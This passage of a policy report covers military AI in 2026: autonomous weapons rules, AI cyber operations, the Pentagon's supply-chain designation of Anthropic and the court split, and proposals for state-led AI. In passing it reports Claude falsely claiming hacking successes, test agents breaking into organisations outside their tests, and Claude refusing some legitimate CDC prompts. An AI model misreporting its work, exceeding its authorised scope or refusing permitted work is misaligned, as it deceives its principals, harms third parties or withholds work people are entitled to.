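National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its leader, and the special purchasing powers may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with less power over purchasing. Defense Daily considers support in Congress for a new command tenuous. If Congress does not act, the memo calls for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has, which would probably produce a weaker command than the one he announced.

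### British and German purchases

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems. It recommended that the army draw 20% of its striking power from crewed vehicles, 40% from reusable drones, and 40% from shells, missiles and single-use drones. In the same year Britain spent nearly £30 million on attack drones for Ukraine from the American company Anduril.

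In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved first orders of attack drones for Germany's own forces, partly to equip the brigade in Lithuania. The orders, worth about €540 million, went to two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark. Helsing advertises that its HX-2 drone can search for and re-identify targets without a radio link, and that a person stays involved in every critical decision. The drone's software could therefore support more autonomy than Helsing says customers will use, so the degree of human control depends largely on the rules each army adopts.

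### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human operator to be "in the loop". A commander who studies an area, concludes that no civilians are there and releases drones to hunt tanks for an hour might well comply. Pentagon officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop". Anthropic wanted a firmer limit in its contract, a guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

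Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. Developers must test a weapon against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. A statute listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days.

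Outsiders cannot tell how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the directive as a serious effort but an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. The Government Accountability Office later audited ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. Officials on four of the projects told the auditors that their requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so they may still improve. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office responsible for teaching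 the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known. The Pentagon's thinking has since changed. In its unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026, it foresees AI that starts actions while people monitor it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's warning that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

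Congress could make the rules harder to change. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the human-judgment rule and the reviews into law. It would also require a way for operators to stop a weapon, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a log of failures and near misses. It would forbid AI from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. But the Pentagon has asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee the testing (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), and strict test requirements will achieve little if too few people are left to run the tests.

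### The UN talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief welcomed the agreement, while the Red Cross regretted that it included no mandate to negotiate binding rules.

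About 100 countries wanted rules on autonomous weapons soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any of the 128 members of the UN convention under which the talks were held can block a decision, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former officers therefore want governments to prepare for talks outside the UN framework. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs negotiated treaties this way in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither, and five European countries near Russia have since left the landmine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably bind few of the states that build the most advanced of these weapons.

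### The case for these weapons and the case against

Missile defence provides the best evidence in favour of autonomous weapons. A fast missile that appears over the horizon gives a ship's crew well under a minute to react, and ships have carried guns that can respond automatically since about 1980. Soldiers on land could soon have as little time to react to large groups of attacking drones. Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons would let a smaller force hold off a larger one with fewer of its own soldiers at risk, and that a country without them might lose to one that has them. They add that a drone that recognises tanks may kill fewer civilians in a village than the artillery barrage a commander would otherwise use, and that it does not fire out of fear or revenge.

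The comparison is much less favourable when the target is a person. Tanks have a distinctive shape, but a fighter and a farmer may differ only in what they are doing. The laws of war also protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender and require commanders to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military gain. No armed force has published a test showing that software can make these judgments reliably in battle.

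Autonomous weapons can also repeat an error more widely than a soldier can. If 1,000 drones run the same faulty software, each could misidentify a bus as a missile launcher before anyone corrects the fault. It may be hard to hold anyone responsible if the commander followed the rules and the programmers could not have foreseen the failure. Even defensive systems with people in charge have failed. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft after misidentifying them, killing three airmen, partly because the crews trusted the automated identification.

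The evidence gives reasonable support for letting machines select missiles, drones and warships as targets in places with few civilians, but very little for letting them select people. Similarly, the Red Cross wants governments to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. Generals could object that infantry do much of the fighting in a war like Ukraine's, so such a ban would rule out many of the targets they most want to hit. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads American special forces, told a conference that he could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but that people would first need confidence that it would use violence only where they intended.

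### AI in cyber operations

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber operations, and governments publish much less about them. Most cyberattacks exploit a software flaw, a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. A frontier model can read a program's code, identify possible flaws, test them and write repairs. Attackers can use the same ability to find flaws. Defenders also have to install the repair on every affected machine, because an attacker needs only one machine without it.

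DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested automatic software repair in a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source software. The finalists' systems, which relied partly on commercial language models, together found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but the systems also found 18 real flaws and produced repairs for 11 of them.

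In April 2026 Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws. The NSA both protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it could use a flaw for either purpose. American officials have a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying. They designed that process for human researchers, and it may not work well if models start finding hundreds of flaws.

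There is little public evidence of Western cyber attacks using AI. Forbes reported in 2025 that US Cyber Command, which carries out American military cyber operations, had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up that builds AI tools for offensive operations. The contract shows that the military is interested in such tools, but not what it has done with them. The most detailed public case concerns China. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Claude also reported successes it had not achieved, so the attackers had to check its results. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for them to verify the account.

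The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published some of the best independent measurements of AI cyber capabilities. It found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about 10% of the time in early 2024 and about 50% in 2025. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had the model attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

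The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-protected system. Developers have released stronger models since then. Many real networks are poorly protected, and in 2026 agents that American developers were testing broke into organisations that were not part of the tests.

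## Who decides how the military may use a company's model

In 2026 the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, the first company to put a frontier model on its classified networks, because Anthropic would not let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Two federal courts have reached opposite results on that decision. OpenAI, Google and others accepted the broad terms that Anthropic refused, though some of them kept limits of their own.

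### From a $200 million contract to a ban

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the most detailed public account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar agreements that summer.

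Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chat website, and the Pentagon demanded an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the company's own policy prohibits it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

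Anthropic did not think Claude reliable enough to control weapons without a person, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators had not foreseen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made these points in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

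Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing mainly about who could rule these uses out. An exception for Anthropic would also have gone against a general policy, because on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI.

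Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day, and the Pentagon kept using Claude in it. Hegseth completed the formal paperwork on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that he thought they were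 "very close".

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. The act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The Pentagon uses this power on roughly 300,000 orders a year, mostly to get parts and materials sooner. In 2020 Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators.

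It is much less clear that the government could use the act to remove a supplier's conditions. Under the regulations, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could argue that the two prohibitions are among its regular terms. The government could reply that Claude Gov would be the same product without them. An order to retrain Claude to refuse fewer tasks would be harder to defend, because Anthropic would have to make something it does not sell. No court has decided either point.

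Judge Lin treated the threat as evidence against the Pentagon, because Hegseth had proposed to call Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he called it a danger. Both claims can be true, since an untrustworthy supplier is most dangerous to a government that depends on it. But an official who expected sabotage would be unlikely to force the company to keep supplying the software.

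### Why the courts split

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and challenges to their use go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March. One, filed in San Francisco, challenged the use of 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The other, filed in the D.C. Circuit (a federal appeals court in Washington), challenged the use of 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing.

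| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
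| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate against speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld by 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert attacks. Congress passed it out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. The Pentagon relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it.

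The government's lawyers did not rebut this, and instead raised the worry that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining objection was that they distrusted Anthropic itself, and Lin found that they based this distrust largely on the company's public criticism.

Lin also found procedural faults. The secretary must consider less intrusive measures, and nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or to keep using it.

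In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the other designation. They relied on the broader wording of § 4713, according to National Law Review, and reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that they took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which requires no bad intention. The judges did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. They also accepted that Hegseth could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing each system that used it.

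Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read § 4713 as covering only subversive or deceptive manipulation, because the words "or otherwise manipulate" come at the end of a list of acts such as sabotage. Judges often interpret the last words of a list in light of the items before them. For example, a rule against bringing "knives, guns or other objects" into a courtroom would not usually cover a pen. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked, even if the restriction was lawful and applied in good faith.

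The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" in the newer law where the older one has "an adversary" and "subvert", and courts usually assume that such differences are deliberate. But its reading covers almost all software, because every developer arranges and controls how its product works. National Law Review notes that this reading would even cover a supplier that can push updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a transport contractor would qualify if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. The secretary must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. The majority deferred to Hegseth on both findings, so these requirements may not restrain a future secretary much.

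The courts disagree more directly about whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its speech. Katsas and Rao saw no causal connection, because Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years without suffering for it and the Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published his views. Lin cited the timing of the ban, which came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and the memo, in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Michael's words make it hard to believe that speech played no part. The refusal probably started the dispute, but the publicity may be why the Pentagon punished Anthropic rather than just ending the contract.

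### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, supported the request along with other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

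Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the Californian ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The same court also refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during a war. The full court had not announced a decision by early December.

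Until it does, the § 4713 designation and Lin's permanent injunction against the government's other measures remain in force, according to National Law Review. The Pentagon can bar contractors from using Claude "as part of the performance of" its contracts. It is unclear whether that covers, for example, accounting software that runs on Claude, so some contractors may drop Anthropic's products altogether. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

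Michael still defends the designation. He told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and that weapons developers make up much of the Pentagon's supply chain (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The limits he described are much broader than the two Anthropic insisted on in the negotiations. He may have been referring to the company's ordinary commercial terms.

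### What other developers agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on the night of 27 February, hours after Hegseth cut off Anthropic. According to extracts that OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After heavy criticism, OpenAI added wording in March that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also runs its own safety filters and keeps the models on cloud servers, so they cannot operate on board a drone.

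The weapons limit adds little to Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that passed the Pentagon's review would probably satisfy OpenAI's clause too. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the policies in force when they signed it, which could matter if the Pentagon loosens the directive. The surveillance limit is stronger because it covers purchased data that the law largely lets the government use. But "deliberate" surveillance may not include information about Americans that the software collects while searching for something else.

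The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the government use its models for "any lawful government purpose" in classified work. The contract reportedly says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If the report is accurate, Google has stated a preference that it has little power to enforce. xAI accepted all lawful uses in February and has published no exceptions. The May agreements for classified networks contain similar wording, but most of the signatories have not published their terms.

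How far a limit binds the Pentagon depends partly on whether the company would ever learn that someone had crossed it.

| Type of limit | Would the company know of a breach? | What could the company do? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use in the contract | Probably not, if the model runs on a closed network | Protest, sue or end the contract |
| Clause that refers to law or Pentagon policy | Probably not, and Pentagon lawyers interpret the policy first | Protest, sue or end the contract |
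| Refusal trained into the model | It does not need to, because the model refuses anyway | Keep or remove the refusal in the next version |
| Filter on servers the company runs | Possibly, if its staff have security clearance | Block the request, unless the contract forbids it |

By this measure Anthropic was not asking for much. Its two prohibitions were promises in a contract, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon could have signed and then secretly broken its promises with little risk of discovery, unless an employee leaked the breach.

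Trained refusals and filters restrict the user most firmly because they work without monitoring, but they can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to fix this. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Katsas and Rao counted past refusals in the Pentagon's favour even though Anthropic had resolved them. On their reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon could use OpenAI's filters as grounds for a designation if it ever had a dispute with the company.

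Amodei wrote to his staff in February that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just replaced his company, and he wrote before OpenAI added the wording on surveillance. His criticism fits the weapons clause better than the later surveillance clause.

### The supplier's veto and the right to refuse

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters choose the president and Congress and can remove them over a war, but have no say in who runs Anthropic. A supplier that rules out lawful uses of an important system makes part of the country's defence policy without answering to the public for it. Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Michael claims that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Such calls would be useless in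 a missile attack, but nothing else in the record suggests that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, puts the argument more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier that military operations depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

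The argument is strongest when the military has no alternative. While Anthropic was the Pentagon's only frontier developer for classified work, its refusal could leave officers without a tool they needed. Other developers have since signed agreements, so one developer's refusal now hurts the Pentagon much less. Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors". But only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, and if all of them refused the same lawful use, an elected government could not use the best technology for that purpose.

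Anthropic's defenders argue that a business is free to decide what it sells and on what terms. They can add that a developer knows a good deal about how its model fails. An engine maker may refuse to approve its engine for an aircraft that would overstrain it, and Anthropic similarly claimed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could test that claim, and could reasonably overrule it if Claude performed well. But testing cannot settle a moral objection, because someone who thinks mass surveillance is wrong does not want a model to make it more effective. A law that permits such surveillance does not oblige every engineer to help with it.

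But a company's principles are weak protection for the public. Managers change, and investors may pressure them to accept a profitable contract. Anthropic has been listed on the stock market since November 2026, which could add to that pressure. Its refusal also did not stop the Pentagon from turning to a competitor with looser terms.

Thayer and Judge Lin agree that Anthropic was free to refuse and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. They disagree about what else the Pentagon may do to a company that refuses. The Pentagon has a sensible reason to keep contractors from building a model it distrusts into its weapons and networks. Hegseth's original order would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails, and the Pentagon had no such reason for that.

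Congress could itself limit how the military uses AI. A ban on mass surveillance with AI, or a firm rule on human control of weapons, would apply to every model the Pentagon used. A contract clause allowing all lawful uses would then exclude any use that broke those laws, without the company having to ask for the restriction.

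## The case for a state-led programme

Even if Congress limited how the military may use AI, private companies would still decide what to build. Some people instead favour state-led development, in which the government sets the goals and directs the work, whether or not it owns the developer.

Supporters make a security argument and a democratic one. The security argument is that AI will soon determine which countries are strongest and companies cannot protect it from spies, so the state must run it. The democratic argument is that nobody should hold so much power without answering to voters. *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), an essay in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that both arguments end with Washington in control. The two arguments differ, however, on how long that control should last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of the security argument, expects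 private companies to develop the civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over. Someone who objects to private ownership itself would have no reason to allow this.

### The security argument

Aschenbrenner worked on a team at OpenAI that studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak. He then founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work of skilled professionals. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He thought that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, and that AGI systems would then take over AI research, make a decade's progress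 in a year, and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He therefore expects China to make stealing the model weights a top priority for its spies. He doubts that a private company could stop them, because researchers would need strict vetting, constant monitoring and rooms built for state secrets, and data centres would need protection from physical attack. He thinks security alone makes a government project necessary.

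Aschenbrenner also thinks that regulation would be too slow. He imagines a crisis in which officials have unclear safety results for a new model and must decide whether to delay the next one by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He compares such decisions to fighting a war, and would rather leave them to a government than to competing start-ups, although he is not confident that a government would handle them well.

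His remaining argument is that the government should command superintelligence, because it would at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, and democracies do not let company heads command nuclear weapons. He adds that courts, laws and the duty of officers to refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special boards of AI companies failed their first test. He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days.

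The risk of theft is a weaker reason for a state-led programme than Aschenbrenner suggests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that it may be impossible to keep model weights from a determined foreign state without government assistance. But the government could guard a private data centre and vet its staff while the company still chose what to train. Rapid progress is a better reason for the state to direct the work, because regulators need time to write and enforce rules. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. His argument therefore depends most on the premise that progress will be fast enough to give one country a decisive military lead within a few years.

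Kannegieter (2024) replied on the legal site Lawfare that Aschenbrenner's claims about imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the doubts about the speed of AI progress. The claim that a lead of months would decide a war remains untested. An army would still have to turn better software into weapons, train people to use them and produce them in quantity.

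The predicted thefts are also hard to check. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). No leak on this scale is known to have been publicly confirmed by the time that period ended in June 2026, but successful spies would try to keep one secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure a national project, makes the stronger claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer.

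The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made the security argument in November 2024 when it called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of Palantir, argued that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power.

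The Commission proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defense secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority an order can have under the Defense Production Act.

The recommendation does not mention state ownership, so the comparison with the Manhattan Project seems to be mainly about urgency and money. The Commission's argument depends most on the premise that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Yet neither of the recommended steps would make model weights harder to steal. If Aschenbrenner is right about Chinese spies, a faster American programme might also speed up China's.

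The Commission's definition of AGI is also unclear. It describes systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system as good as an average person would meet the first half of the definition but not the second, so Congress would have trouble telling when the programme had succeeded.

### The democratic argument

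The journalist Spencer Ackerman, who has long written about American security agencies, wants the state to take over the AI companies completely. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and does not trust its owners to keep it.

To show the danger, Ackerman cites people who have built the technology. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon left the company, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Ackerman also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block models that risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission for any smaller harm, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms legal.

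He argues that the public cannot see inside the companies, so it cannot know whether they are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. If AI might kill everyone, the state has good reason to control it or stop it, whereas if the companies are mainly a financial bubble, prosecutors could deal with any fraud and investors could take the losses.

Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, because France paid large sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied that the owners should get nothing. He sees this as a matter of sovereignty because companies with such a dangerous technology are embedding themselves in the security agencies, and he argues that the people must take the technology from them. He suggests using the Defense Production Act to do so.

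Ackerman's argument depends most on the premise that state ownership would give the public control. A state takeover in 2026 would have put AI under President Trump and the security agencies that Ackerman distrusts. He is writing for a "resurgent American left", which would have to win power before it could run AI as he wants.

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, make a more moderate democratic case in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They want the government to build and run its own data centres and models alongside private ones, and to regulate the private industry much as American law has regulated railways and telephone companies. For example, legislators once barred railways from owning companies whose goods they carried, because a railway that owned a coal company could overcharge rival coal companies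 for transport. A similar rule could keep chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers under separate ownership.

They give four reasons why public AI would help national security:

- The government would no longer depend on a few companies and their owners. They cite Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine uses in the war. Even a small public system would strengthen the government in negotiations, because it could do some of the work itself.
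- Public developers could work on problems that companies neglect for lack of profit, such as veterans' benefits.
- Congress, courts and the press could oversee a public system more closely than a private one. Sitaraman and Pascal admit that the government has abused surveillance powers, so they also call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.
- If a model turns out to be extremely dangerous, accountable officials in a closed facility should encounter it first, rather than executives under pressure to release it.

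Existing American programmes fall well short of this. The National AI Research Resource gives researchers access to computing, but companies provide much of it. The Department of Energy asked for $455 million for its own AI programme, and Sitaraman and Pascal doubted this was enough. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend trillions, and he dismisses plans for a public cloud with a few hundred million dollars of computing as a category error. In a later paper, Sitaraman and Karun Parek compared public AI programmes in nine countries. They found four common approaches, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*. Only one is the kind of "public option" that Sitaraman and Pascal proposed.

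In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on government supercomputing and in the AI industry, argues that the government cannot simply hire "affordable" experts whom the leading developers also want. He adds that the Department of Energy already runs successful supercomputing programmes through contractors. He also asked when a major technology company had ever withheld an important product because of a political disagreement with the government. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a partial answer, though the company offered to ease the switch to a rival.

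The Vanderbilt proposal requires much less trust in the state than Ackerman's, because private developers would remain as an alternative. It mainly assumes that a public developer would be more accountable than a private one and that its models would be good enough to use. If officials avoided a public model because it was years behind, the government would still depend on private developers.

In March 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. The journalist Casey Newton does not think Altman wants the government to take over AI companies, at least for now.

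### How a takeover could happen in stages

Aschenbrenner thinks that developers might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does, or that the leading ones would agree, more or less "voluntarily", to merge into a joint venture with the government. A few hundred core researchers would then move to a secure site. He does not expect the government to seize the companies suddenly. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation has already begun through government shareholdings, subsidies, export controls and vetoes. Its definition of nationalisation is broad enough to cover many arms manufacturers, but governments could well increase their control gradually in this way.

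A gradual American takeover might look like this:

| Stage | What changes | Legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Developers come to rely on federal contracts and priority for chips | Spending laws and the Defense Production Act | Congress must provide the money |
| Security | The government vets staff and guards data centres | Conditions in contracts for secret work | A company can decline the contract |
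| Secrecy | Researchers may no longer publish important methods | Probably a new law | Freedom of speech |
| Merger | Developers pool their staff and chips | Agreement between the companies | Shareholders and competition law |
| Ownership | The state takes the company or its weights | A new law | The state must pay |

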